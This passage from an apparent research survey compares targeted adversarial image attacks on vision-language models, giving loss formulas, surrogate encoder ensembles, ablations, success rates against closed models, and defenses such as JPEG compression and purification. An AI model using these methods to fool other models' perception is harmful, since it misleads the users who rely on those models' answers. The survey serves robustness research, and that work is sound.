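The Q-Former, short for querying transformer, is the projector that came with BLIP-2, and InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 also use it. Where LLaVA's projector passes on all 576 patch tokens, the Q-Former passes on 32 vectors, however many patches there are. Each starts as a learned query *q<sub>i</sub>*, the same for every picture, and collects information by cross-attention:

$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

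Here *v<sub>j</sub>* is a vector computed from patch *j*, and the weights *a<sub>ij</sub>* add up to 1 and are larger for patches that match the query. One query might give most weight to patches of a car and another to patches of the road behind it. The module repeats this over several layers, and the queries also exchange information with each other.

BLIP-2 trained the Q-Former in two stages. In the first, the Q-Former was connected to the vision encoder and used its own text transformer instead of a large language model. It learned to give matching pictures and captions similar vectors, to predict whether a caption fits a picture, and to generate a caption from the query outputs. In the second stage, BLIP-2 attached a frozen language model and tuned the Q-Former to produce input that this model could use.

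IPGA attacks the Q-Former after its first training stage, before it is fitted to a particular language model. Cao and colleagues reason that the resulting adversarial images should transfer better to VLMs that use other language models. They also expect the Q-Former's 32 separate vectors to give finer control than a single embedding of the whole image.

### IPGA's three projector losses

IPGA turns the three first-stage training tasks into attack losses. Each loss pulls the image towards the target text and away from the text that describes the clean photograph.

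The contrastive loss compares every query output with a text and keeps only the best match. If *s*<sub>target</sub> and *s*<sub>clean</sub> are the highest cosine similarities that any of the 32 outputs has with the two texts, the loss is

$$L_{\text{contrast}} = -s_{\text{target}} + \gamma \max\left(s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{target}},\, 0\right)$$

The second term applies only while the old description fits better than the new one. Because only the best match counts, one query can match the target while the others stay the same.

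The matching loss uses the Q-Former's classifier, which predicts whether an image and a text match. The loss is lowest when the classifier predicts that the adversarial image matches the target text and doesn't match the clean text.

The text-generation loss is an output loss of the kind the forty-model study used, but the text comes from the Q-Former's small text transformer instead of a VLM's language model. With *ℓ* as the negative log-probability of each text given all the query outputs, it is

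$$L_{\text{gen}} = \ell_{\text{target}} - \gamma \max\left(\ell_{\text{clean}} - \ell_{\text{target}},\, 0\right)$$

As printed, the second term here applies only once the target text is more likely than the clean text. If the target's loss is 5 and the clean text's is 2, the total is 5. If the losses become 2 and 6, the total is 2 − 4 = −2, and the search can keep lowering it by making the clean text less likely.

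To change what a whole picture appears to show, IPGA combines these with a loss on the encoder's final embedding:

$$L_{\text{IPGA}} = \alpha \left( L_{\text{contrast}} + L_{\text{gen}} + L_{\text{match}} \right) + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{encoder}}$$

The encoder loss pulls the image toward the target text and pushes it away from the clean text. All of IPGA's losses therefore use text targets, so IPGA needs no generated picture.

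In the ablation, all three projector losses contributed, text generation the most. The best of five values for *α* was 0.25, so both the encoder and the projector were useful. The projector's share of the effect isn't necessarily a quarter, because a log-probability can be many times larger than a cosine. Scores were lowest when *γ* was set to remove the push away from the clean text. Most of the earlier attacks in the comparison lack such a push, so some of IPGA's lead may come from the push rather than the projector.

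### Transfer to models without a Q-Former

Cao and colleagues tested five open VLMs at 8/255 with 200 steps and momentum. Every attack used the victim's own vision encoder, and IPGA added a first-stage Q-Former to it. The table gives the average CLIP score between the answer and the target text.

| Victim | Projector | Clean | Text target | Image target | IPGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | Q-Former | 0.476 | 0.751 | 0.767 | 0.827 |
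| InstructBLIP | Q-Former | 0.491 | 0.733 | 0.745 | 0.806 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Q-Former and a linear layer | 0.405 | 0.679 | 0.693 | 0.751 |
| LLaVA | no Q-Former | 0.447 | 0.667 | 0.689 | 0.708 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | no Q-Former | 0.430 | 0.610 | 0.618 | 0.631 |

IPGA scored highest on all five victims, so the attack carries over to VLMs without a Q-Former. But its lead over the image target is about 0.06 on the three victims that have a Q-Former and 0.02 or less on the two that don't. Most of the gain from the Q-Former seems to depend on the victim having a similar module.

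In a second test, the attack aimed to change only one answer about each photograph, such as the colour of a car, while the answer to an unrelated question stayed correct. A variant called IPGA-R picks the three query outputs closest to the target text and penalises changes to the other 29. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of target questions for which the model gave the attacker's answer, and the second is the share of unrelated questions it still answered correctly.

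| Attack | BLIP-2 | LLaVA | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text target | 70.2% / 70.3% | 47.0% / 74.7% | 10.4% / 93.4% |
| Image target | 64.0% / 72.5% | 46.1% / 71.0% | 8.0% / 93.4% |
| Chain of Attack | 81.6% / 60.9% | 61.2% / 64.6% | 8.8% / 92.8% |
| IPGA | 83.0% / 80.6% | 66.3% / 74.7% | 15.0% / 92.6% |
| IPGA-R | 83.3% / 85.2% | 65.5% / 76.7% | 16.6% / 93.2% |

IPGA-R gave finer control than Chain of Attack on BLIP-2, changing slightly more of the target answers and leaving many more of the others intact. Its advantage was smaller on LLaVA. On GPT-4, tested with 500 images, the attack seldom worked.

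In this test, the text target did slightly better than the image target on all five open victims and both closed ones, although image targets usually do better. A picture generated from "the color of this car is red" will probably show a different car in a different street, so matching it pulls the adversarial image towards many details the attacker doesn't want. An image target is better suited to replacing the whole scene than to changing a single attribute.

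JPEG compression undid much of the effect of both SGHA-Attack and IPGA. On LLaVA, it lowered SGHA-Attack's success rate from 96.4% to 38.1% and IPGA-R's from 65.5% to 13.7%. On BLIP-2, SGHA-Attack's rate fell from 94.7% to 27.4% and IPGA-R's from 83.3% to 22.2%. The perturbations apparently depend on fine pixel patterns, even when the loss targets content in several parts of the model.

### Whether the training stage matters

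Cao and colleagues argue that the first-stage Q-Former transfers better, but their ablations don't compare it with a Q-Former after the second stage. Their experiments show that adding a first-stage Q-Former to the encoder helps, but not that stopping before the second stage is the reason.

*The Security Threat of Compressed Projectors in Large Vision-Language Models* tested untargeted attacks on Q-Formers already tuned to language models. The attacker knew the victim's vision encoder and maximised the squared distance between the outputs for the clean and altered images, at either the encoder or the projector. Each attack ran for 20 steps with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table gives accuracy on questions about images, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The first four victims are versions of InstructBLIP with different language models.

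| Victim | Clean | Encoder | Victim's own projector | Another version's projector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5-XL | 72.4 | 43.5 | 34.2 | 38.6 |
| FlanT5-XXL | 71.9 | 43.6 | 31.0 | 38.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | 75.5 | 44.9 | 41.5 | 39.8 |
| Vicuna-13B | 68.2 | 42.0 | 37.0 | 40.2 |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 77.3 | 69.3 | 71.2 | – |
| LLaVA 1.5 13B | 78.6 | 70.6 | 72.9 | – |

The last column uses the Q-Former from the Vicuna-7B version, except for the Vicuna-7B victim, where it comes from the 13B version. A Q-Former tuned to a different language model still gave a stronger attack than the encoder alone on all four victims, and on Vicuna-7B it worked better than the victim's own Q-Former. Tuning to a language model therefore doesn't destroy transfer between Q-Formers, which weakens the case for avoiding the second stage. However, these attacks were untargeted, which is easier because any wrong answer counts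 as a success. A targeted attack might be more sensitive to the tuning.

The same study trained new Q-Formers from scratch and varied the first-stage tasks. Attacks with Q-Formers trained on all three tasks lowered average accuracy to 40.4, and captioning alone gave 40.7. Contrastive training alone gave 43.8 and matching alone gave 48.2, neither better than the 43.5 from attacking the encoder. The strong result from captioning agrees with IPGA's ablation, in which the text-generation loss mattered most. Caption training apparently makes the query outputs hold the information that a language model later uses.

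Moving the loss to LLaVA's projector made the attack slightly weaker. This could be because LLaVA passes on many more tokens than the Q-Former does, so the researchers tested the attack with neighbouring tokens averaged until 36 were left. Attacking the projector still did no better than attacking the encoder. LLaVA's projector only converts each token, whereas the Q-Former selects which visual information to pass on, and an attack on the Q-Former may be able to exploit that selection.

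The encoder attack in this comparison was weak, so the comparison may exaggerate the Q-Former's vulnerability. The attack left LLaVA 1.5 7B with an accuracy of 69.3. VEAttack, using a cosine loss and 100 steps, lowered the same model to 38.4 on the same kind of questions with half the budget. A better encoder loss might narrow the gap on InstructBLIP too.

### Middle layers compared with the projector

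SGHA-Attack and IPGA are based on different explanations of overfitting. In SGHA-Attack, Wang and colleagues blame the encoder's final embedding and look for more general features in earlier layers. In IPGA, Cao and colleagues think that a single global vector loses too much detail, and look for that detail in the module after the encoder. Both studies ran AttackVLM with COCO captions as text targets at 8/255, so it can serve as a common reference point for their CLIP scores.

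| Victim | Text target → IPGA | Text target → SGHA-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 0.751 → 0.827 | 0.751 → 0.828 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.733 → 0.806 | 0.750 → 0.826 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.679 → 0.751 | 0.546 → 0.637 |
| LLaVA | 0.667 → 0.708 | 0.513 → 0.704 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.610 → 0.631 | 0.350 → 0.568 |

The two methods gained about the same on the three victims with a Q-Former. On LLaVA and LLaVA-NeXT, SGHA-Attack gained five to ten times as much as the other method, which suggests that a loss is more widely useful in the middle layers.

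But the text target was far stronger in the study by Cao and colleagues, who ran twice as many steps and used momentum. It raised the score over the clean photographs by 0.22 on LLaVA, compared with 0.15 in the other study, and by 0.18 on LLaVA-NeXT, compared with 0.06. A longer search at the final embedding may achieve some of SGHA-Attack's gain on these models, much as extra steps changed the results for the logit loss. The clean scores also differ by up to 0.14 between the studies, so the final scores are not directly comparable. Running both attacks on LLaVA with the same number of steps and the same momentum would largely show how much of the gain comes from the search.

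Neither comparison covers the harder case of victims with other encoders, which Zhang and colleagues identified as the weak point of encoder-based attacks. In *On Evaluating the Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Yang and colleagues tested an untargeted attack, MABA, only on VLMs whose vision encoders differ from the surrogate, CLIP ViT-L/14. MABA also combines middle layers with a stand-in for the projector.

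At layers 12 to 17 of 24, MABA subtracts the average token from all the tokens, which leaves the differences between parts of the picture. A singular value decomposition splits these differences into patterns, and each singular value *σ* measures how strong one pattern is. The attack shrinks the ten strongest:

$$L_{\text{spec}} = \frac{1}{6} \sum_{\ell=12}^{17} \sum_{i=1}^{10} \left(\sigma_i^{(\ell)}\right)^{2.5}$$

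Reducing every singular value to zero would make all the tokens identical, so the encoder could no longer tell one part of the picture from another. In tests on Qwen2.5-VL that suppressed between 0% and 25% of the singular values, suppressing about 5% worked best.

Li and colleagues use a matrix as a stand-in for the projector. It reduces CLIP's final embeddings from 768 dimensions to 676 and is chosen to preserve what images and captions have in common. The attack pushes the reduced image embedding away from that of the true caption. This differs much less from an ordinary embedding loss than attacking a Q-Former does, because it keeps 88% of the dimensions and doesn't use the patch tokens. They trained the matrix on the same collection they drew their test images from, which may have helped the attack slightly.

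With a budget of 16/255, MABA lowered GPT-4o's ratings of Qwen2.5-VL's and InternVL3's captions from 80 to 27 out of 100. The strongest earlier attack in the test lowered them to 47 and 43, respectively. For GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, MABA lowered the ratings from between 81 and 85 to between 39 and 44. These results show that a loss with a middle-layer component can greatly lower caption ratings across different encoders. However, MABA's lead could have other causes, because the earlier attacks were targeted, which makes it harder to move as far as possible from the truth, and MABA also used augmentation from another attack.

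The same experiments included VLM families that pair one vision encoder with language models of different sizes. Under attack, Qwen2.5-VL's captions were about as bad with 3 billion parameters as with 72 billion. The InternVL3 models with a 6-billion-parameter encoder were more robust than those with a 300-million-parameter one, but their language models were also larger. These results are consistent with the attack doing most of its damage in the encoder, with little of it corrected by the projector or language model. All the Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 models tested use a small multi-layer network as the projector, as LLaVA 1.5 does, so IPGA's larger gains on Q-Former models may not extend to them.

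## Ensembles of vision encoders against closed models

M-Attack, the random-crop attack that provided the image target in the GPT-4o experiment, computes its loss on three CLIP encoders. Most later attacks on closed VLMs build on it. These attacks mostly fail on recent closed models when they use one encoder, but with three they succeed on about a quarter to three quarters of images, depending on the attack and the victim model. Beyond three, the choice of encoders seems to matter more than their number. OpenAI's GPT-6 models are the most resistant of the latest models tested, although the best attack still succeeds against them on most images.

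### From one encoder to three

M-Attack maximises the average similarity between the altered image and a target picture over *M* encoders:

$$L_{\text{ens}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \cos\left(f_m(c(x+\delta)),\; f_m(c'(x_{\text{target}}))\right)$$

Here *c* and *c′* are random crops, redrawn at every step, that cover at least half of each picture. Matching whole images instead of crops brought the surrogates' embeddings closest to the target, but the resulting images transferred worst.

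The three surrogates are ViT-B/16, ViT-B/32 and the larger ViT-g/14. The number after the slash is the patch width in pixels, so ViT-B/32 divides the image into the largest patches. A pattern that exploits a peculiarity of one encoder raises only one of the three terms, so the search favours patterns that all three encoders respond to.

In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) measured what the extra encoders contribute by running four attacks with the usual ensemble and again with ViT-B/16 alone. Their own method, FRA-Attack, matches fine-scale differences between patch tokens and filters rapid pixel-to-pixel variation out of the gradient. The table gives success rates with one encoder and with the ensemble.

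| Attack | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 2% → 23% | 1% → 49% | 2% → 27% |
| FOA-Attack | 3% → 27% | 7% → 51% | 5% → 31% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 7% → 38% | 13% → 65% | 7% → 48% |
| FRA-Attack | 6% → 45% | 23% → 77% | 14% → 51% |

The ensemble adds 21 to 54 points, more than any change of loss in the table. In the forty-model study, optimising on eight whole VLMs instead of one did not help, but that study also had a different goal and a different loss.

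ViT-B/16 may have been an unlucky choice of single surrogate, because encoders differ a lot in how well attacks made on them transfer to a given victim. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* reports M-Attack's results with each encoder removed in turn.

| Surrogates | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| Without ViT-B/32 | 91% | 81% | 3% |
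| Without ViT-B/16 | 85% | 76% | 17% |
| Without ViT-g/14 | 66% | 39% | 17% |

ViT-B/32 contributed almost nothing on GPT-4o and Gemini, where ViT-g/14 mattered most, but without ViT-B/32 the attack nearly always failed on Claude. The ensemble may therefore help both by discouraging patterns that only one encoder responds to and by making it more likely that at least one surrogate resembles the victim model.

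### Matching patches and reweighting encoders

M-Attack compares one embedding per crop, while FOA-Attack also compares patch tokens. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes FOA-Attack and extends it. For each encoder, the attack groups the patch tokens of the altered image and of the target into a few clusters, ten by default in the extended version. It then matches the two sets of clusters by optimal transport, which minimizes the total distance between matched clusters. The distance between two clusters is 1 minus their cosine similarity.

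Suppose the altered image has one cluster that looks like a dog and one that looks like a road, and the target has a dog and some grass.

| | Target's dog | Target's grass |
|---|---|---|
| Dog-like cluster | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Road cluster | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Pairing dog with dog and road with grass gives an average mismatch of 0.45, against 0.85 for the other pairing. But the road and the grass have little in common, and part of the optimisation still goes toward making them alike. The extended version, IAU-FOA, gives less weight to clusters without a good counterpart. It also varies the brightness and colour balance of the image at each step.

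Jia and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a single step guided by optimal transport improves the attack on the victim more than a step that weights all cluster pairs equally. One condition is that aligning the correct pairs on the surrogate also improves the attack on the victim. This assumes much of what has to be shown about transfer, so the proof gives limited support for the method.

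The other change concerns the average over encoders. A plain average cannot distinguish similarities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 from three similarities of 0.5, although the second image seems more likely to transfer. FOA-Attack therefore adjusts the weights during the search. In the extended version, *q<sub>m</sub>* is encoder *m*'s current alignment score divided by its previous one, and the weight is

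$$\omega_m = M\,\frac{e^{q_m}}{\sum_n e^{q_n}}$$

If one encoder's score has just risen by 10%, another's by 2% and the third's not at all, the weights are 1.06, 0.98 and 0.96. Small changes in the scores leave the weights almost equal. The rule also gives the most weight to the encoder that has just improved most, rather than to the one that lags behind, so it does not directly correct the imbalance in the example.

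FOA-Attack improves modestly on M-Attack. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested both attacks on six closed models with 1,000 image pairs. FOA-Attack scored 3 to 7 points higher on every model, but took 245 seconds per image, compared with 105 for M-Attack.

### Reducing the noise in the gradient

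M-Attack-V2 addresses a side effect of the cropping. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* that M-Attack's gradients at consecutive steps were nearly orthogonal, even where the crops overlapped. A vision transformer divides its input along a fixed grid, so shifting a crop by a few pixels changes the content of every patch. Cropping the target adds to the problem by changing what the attack optimizes toward at each step.

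Their remedy is to average the gradients of several crops before each step. If single-crop gradients have variance *σ*² and the crop-specific parts of any two have an average correlation *ρ*, the variance of an average over *K* crops is at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\rho\,\sigma^2$$

With a correlation of 0.05, ten crops, the number M-Attack-V2 uses, reduce the variance to about 15% of its original value, and a hundred crops reduce it to about 6%. No number of crops brings this bound below 5%, because the correlated part does not average out.

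It also crops the target only lightly and adds two similar photographs as extra targets. Finally, it uses momentum and a fourth surrogate, a second ViT-B/32 trained on different data. Together, these changes raised the cosine similarity between successive gradients from near 0 to about 0.2.

In an ablation, removing both the crop averaging and the extra targets lowered success from 58% to 32% on GPT-6 Luna and from 68% to 49% on GPT-6 Astra. Momentum helped on Luna but made no clear difference on Astra. The extra targets may not matter on every victim model. Yuan and colleagues ran M-Attack-V2 without them and got 37.9% on GPT-5.4, while Wang and colleagues, who say they used each attack's default settings, got 36.9%.

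### Middle layers on closed models

PRAF-Attack, by Wang and colleagues, uses middle layers again. It picks layers where the gradient of a loss at that layer points in a similar direction to the gradient of the usual loss on the final embedding. Like ILA's disturbance rule, this selection doesn't require the victim model. At the chosen layers, the attack matches class tokens and the 60% of patch tokens that are already most similar to the target's. The target image starts as a coarse 56-pixel version and becomes sharper in two stages.

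The ablation used 100 image pairs.

| Version | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | LLaVA 1.6 13B | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 | Claude 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 92% | 94% | 69% | 76% | 76% |
| Without coarse-to-fine targets | 88% | 93% | 68% | 70% | 69% |
| Without patch filtering | 86% | 90% | 64% | 73% | 68% |
| Without layer selection | 77% | 90% | 36% | 51% | 60% |

The last row is the most relevant to where a loss should be measured. SGHA-Attack's ablation tested only open victim models, some of which probably shared the surrogate's encoder. Here, the module that brings in the middle layers adds 33 points on GPT-5.4 and 25 on Gemini 3.1, and neither difference is plausibly due to chance.

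Depth may not be the main reason. Another test put all the weight of the middle-layer loss on class tokens. Success was then 85% on Qwen2.5-VL and 82% on LLaVA, an average of 83.5%, the same as the average of the two rates in the last row. If that row contains no middle-layer loss, as seems likely, matching class tokens at middle layers did not raise average success on these two victims. The benefit appeared only when the loss included patch tokens. Testing a version that matches patch tokens only at the final layer would show how much depth adds.

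### Which encoders to combine

Zhao and colleagues chose the surrogates for M-Attack-V2 from ten encoders after scoring how well images made on each one transferred to the embeddings of the others. They concluded that transfer between different patch sizes was hardest, but their scores only partly support this. Images made on most of the encoders with 14-pixel patches scored higher on encoders with 16-pixel patches than on others with 14-pixel patches. The encoders' training made a clearer difference. Images made on CLIP encoders scored between 0.24 and 0.61 on other CLIP encoders, but only 0.09 to 0.27 on DINOv2, which was trained without text.

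Results on closed models were more striking.

| Surrogates for M-Attack-V2 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two DINOv2, 14-pixel patches | 91% | 5% | 81% |
| Two CLIP, 14-pixel patches | 94% | 6% | 92% |
| Two CLIP, 16-pixel patches | 96% | 16% | 91% |
| Two CLIP, 32-pixel patches | 79% | 70% | 59% |
| Four CLIP, mixed patches | 99% | 67% | 97% |

For each victim, some pair of encoders did about as well as all four together. The advantage of using all four is that one image works on all three victims. Attacks on Claude worked almost only with surrogates that use 32-pixel patches, as in M-Attack's ablation. Patch size is a plausible explanation, but Anthropic does not disclose Claude's encoder, and these surrogates also differ from the others in other ways.

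The DINOv2 row also shows that a surrogate trained without captions can mislead GPT-4o. In Zhang and colleagues' encoder study, DINOv2 had been the weakest of four surrogates against LLaVA.

The selection relied on these same three closed models, so success rates on them overstate pure transfer a little. The other four-encoder mixtures did about equally well, reaching 97% to 99% on GPT-4o, and one beat the chosen set on Claude by 73% to 67%. These differences are too small to mean much with only 100 images.

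PRAF-Attack uses three CLIP encoders, DINOv2, and the vision encoder of InternVL3-1B, a small VLM. It takes this set from MPCAttack, another 2026 attack. Wang and colleagues gave the older attacks the same five encoders, so we can separate the effect of the set from that of the method. The success rates below are averages over their six open victim models.

| Attack | Its own surrogates | The five encoders |
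|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 56.3% | 68.1% |
| FOA-Attack | 60.4% | 72.5% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 74.4% | 78.7% |
| MPCAttack | – | 79.9% |
| PRAF-Attack | – | 87.7% |

Adding the two encoders improved M-Attack by 12 points, and PRAF-Attack's loss and search added another 20. Part of the first gain may come from using surrogate models related to the victim models. M-Attack improved most, by 23 points, on InternVL3-78B, a larger model in the same family as the added InternVL3-1B. But it improved least, by 7.5 points, on InternVL3.5-14B, from the next version of that family.

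An attacker can weight the surrogates separately for each image instead of choosing a fixed set. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) introduces VISTA, which hides parts of an image from an open VLM and uses the changes in its answers to map the regions that matter. A surrogate gets more weight if its attention agrees with the map and if its patch size is close to 32 pixels, the width of the map's squares. The patch-size rule has no obvious link to how a victim model processes images, but it happens to favour the kind of encoder that worked against Claude.

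### Recent closed models

A revised evaluation of M-Attack-V2 includes the most recent victim models in these studies. It used 100 image pairs, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and a lenient success threshold of a similarity score above 0.3.

| Attack and surrogates | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Grok 4.7 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack, three CLIP | 40% | 40% | 24% | 85% | 95% | 88% |
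| FOA-Attack, three CLIP | 44% | 45% | 22% | 87% | 97% | 92% |
| MPCAttack, five encoders | 48% | 38% | 49% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| M-Attack-V2, four CLIP | 60% | 61% | 76% | 97% | 98% | 95% |
| M-Attack-V2, MPCAttack's five | 74% | 62% | 81% | 98% | 100% | 99% |
| M-Attack-V2, all six | 73% | 75% | 83% | 99% | 99% | 99% |

The three GPT-6 models are the most resistant, and the other three offer little resistance to any attack in the table. With the same five encoders, M-Attack-V2 beat MPCAttack by 24 to 32 points on the GPT-6 models, so the loss and search still matter when the ensemble is the same. The last two rows differ only in the fourth CLIP encoder, which made a clear difference on at most one model, GPT-6.1 Sol.

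The individual success rates vary between experiments. M-Attack-V2 with four CLIP encoders succeeded on 76% of images with GPT-6 Luna here but on 58% in the ablation, a larger difference than chance would normally produce with 100 images. In a more reliable run with 1,000 pairs, M-Attack-V2 had success rates of 53% on Astra, 52% on Sol and 61% on Luna, compared with 28%, 26% and 32% for M-Attack. M-Attack-V2 reached 97% on Grok and 88% on Gemini.

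Newer models are not always harder to fool. Under the same threshold, M-Attack's success rate fell from 98% on GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting to 40% on GPT-6 Astra, but rose from 26% on Claude 3.5 to 85% on Sonnet 5.5. The later tests used a different model as the judge, but that alone is unlikely to explain why the rates moved in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues also found that all five of the strongest attacks worked better on Claude 4.7 than on Claude 4.6. OpenAI has not said what changed in its models, so the cause of the drop could be a new encoder, different image processing or training against such images.

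Reasoning offers little protection. In tests from May 2026, Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with their reasoning versions. No attack's success rate changed by as much as four percentage points in either direction. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the attacks corrupt what the model sees before any reasoning starts. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 98% of images against OpenAI's o3, which can zoom into an image while it reasons. The model sometimes detected odd patches in the images but still described the target.

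Gemma 3 27B was the most resistant open model that Yuan and colleagues tested, and FRA-Attack succeeded on 28% of images against it. That figure may be too high, because four weak attacks that succeeded on at most 2% of images elsewhere reached 9% to 16% on Gemma. Its answers may sometimes have resembled the target by accident.

Two studies from October 2026 tested other victim models. Jia and colleagues included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and report that IAU-FOA did better than earlier attacks. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. VISTA's highest success rates were 93% of images without querying the victim and 97% with queries.

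All these rates depend on a large perturbation budget. M-Attack-V2 succeeded against the GPT-6 models on 44% to 51% of images at 8/255 and on 13% to 20% at 4/255. Changes made with the larger budget are also sometimes visible. When Zhao and colleagues asked people to look for altered images, participants identified 42% of those made at 16/255 and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean ones.

Cleaning an image before the model sees it can help if the cleaning is thorough enough. JPEG compression only lowered M-Attack-V2's success rate on GPT-4o from 99% to 97%, although it had undone most of SGHA-Attack's effect on LLaVA at half the budget. Purification with a diffusion model lowered M-Attack-V2's rate to 72% at a mild setting and 7% at a strong one. The strong setting nearly regenerates the image, so it may also remove details that a user needs.

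### Why one attack has rates of 95%, 82% and 47%

Published success rates for M-Attack on GPT-4o differ by a factor of two, although every test used three CLIP surrogates, a budget of 16/255 and 300 steps. The original paper reports 95%, Huang and colleagues report 82% in their comparison of text and image targets, and the SGHA-Attack study reports 47%.

Part of the difference comes from the images. The 95% is for 100 pairs; with 1,000 pairs and the same threshold of 0.3, *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* reports 86.8%. If Huang and colleagues used 50 images, as their figures suggest, the gap between their 82% and that result could easily be due to chance. A badly generated target picture could also have made a successful attack count as a failure, because they scored the answers against the original captions.

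The 47% probably reflects a stricter success criterion. The judge in the original paper rates similarity from 0 to 1. Its instructions define 0.3 to 0.5 as the same general theme, 0.5 to 0.7 as the same subject with details missing, and 1 as nearly identical in meaning. Two studies with 1,000 pairs each report M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o at several thresholds.

| Threshold | Original paper | Wang and colleagues |
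|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86.8% | – |
| 0.5 | 61.4% | 68.1% |
| 0.6 | 39.9% | 47.8% |
| 0.7 | 39.9% | 38.3% |
| 0.8 | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| 0.9 | 5.6% | 6.4% |

The same attack on the same victim can thus have a success rate of 87% or 6%, depending on the threshold. In the second study, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 cuts the rate from 22.4% to 6.4%. The SGHA-Attack study instead used GPT-4 to classify each answer as matching the target or not, without such a scale. Its 47% success rate is what a threshold of about 0.6 would give, which fits the nearly equal CLIP scores in the studies that reported 82% and 47%.

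Results agree closely when the criterion is the same. Wang et al. and Yuan et al. both used 1,000 pairs and a threshold of 0.5 on GPT-5.4. They found 23.0% and 23.4%, respectively, for M-Attack, and 27.6% and 27.3% for FOA-Attack.

The threshold can change which attack appears better. On Claude 3.5, AnyAttack, which trains a network to produce perturbations, scored 21.1% at a threshold of 0.3, compared with 19.4% for M-Attack, but at 0.5 it scored 4.6% and M-Attack 5.5%. PRAF-Attack led at every threshold that Wang and colleagues tried, but its score on GPT-5.4 fell from 60.8% at 0.5 to 17.7% at 0.8 and 3.0% at 0.9. Even the strongest of these attacks usually makes a resistant model name the target's subject but seldom makes it describe the whole scene.

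Differences in how researchers rerun an attack can matter as much. In its own study, SGHA-Attack included M-Attack's crops and reached 79% on GPT-4o. Zhao and colleagues ran its published objective on three CLIP encoders and got between 1% and 4% on all six recent models, including those that M-Attack fooled at least 85% of the time. They replaced SGHA-Attack's generated reference pictures, which had not been released, with the target photograph. They do not mention adding the crops.
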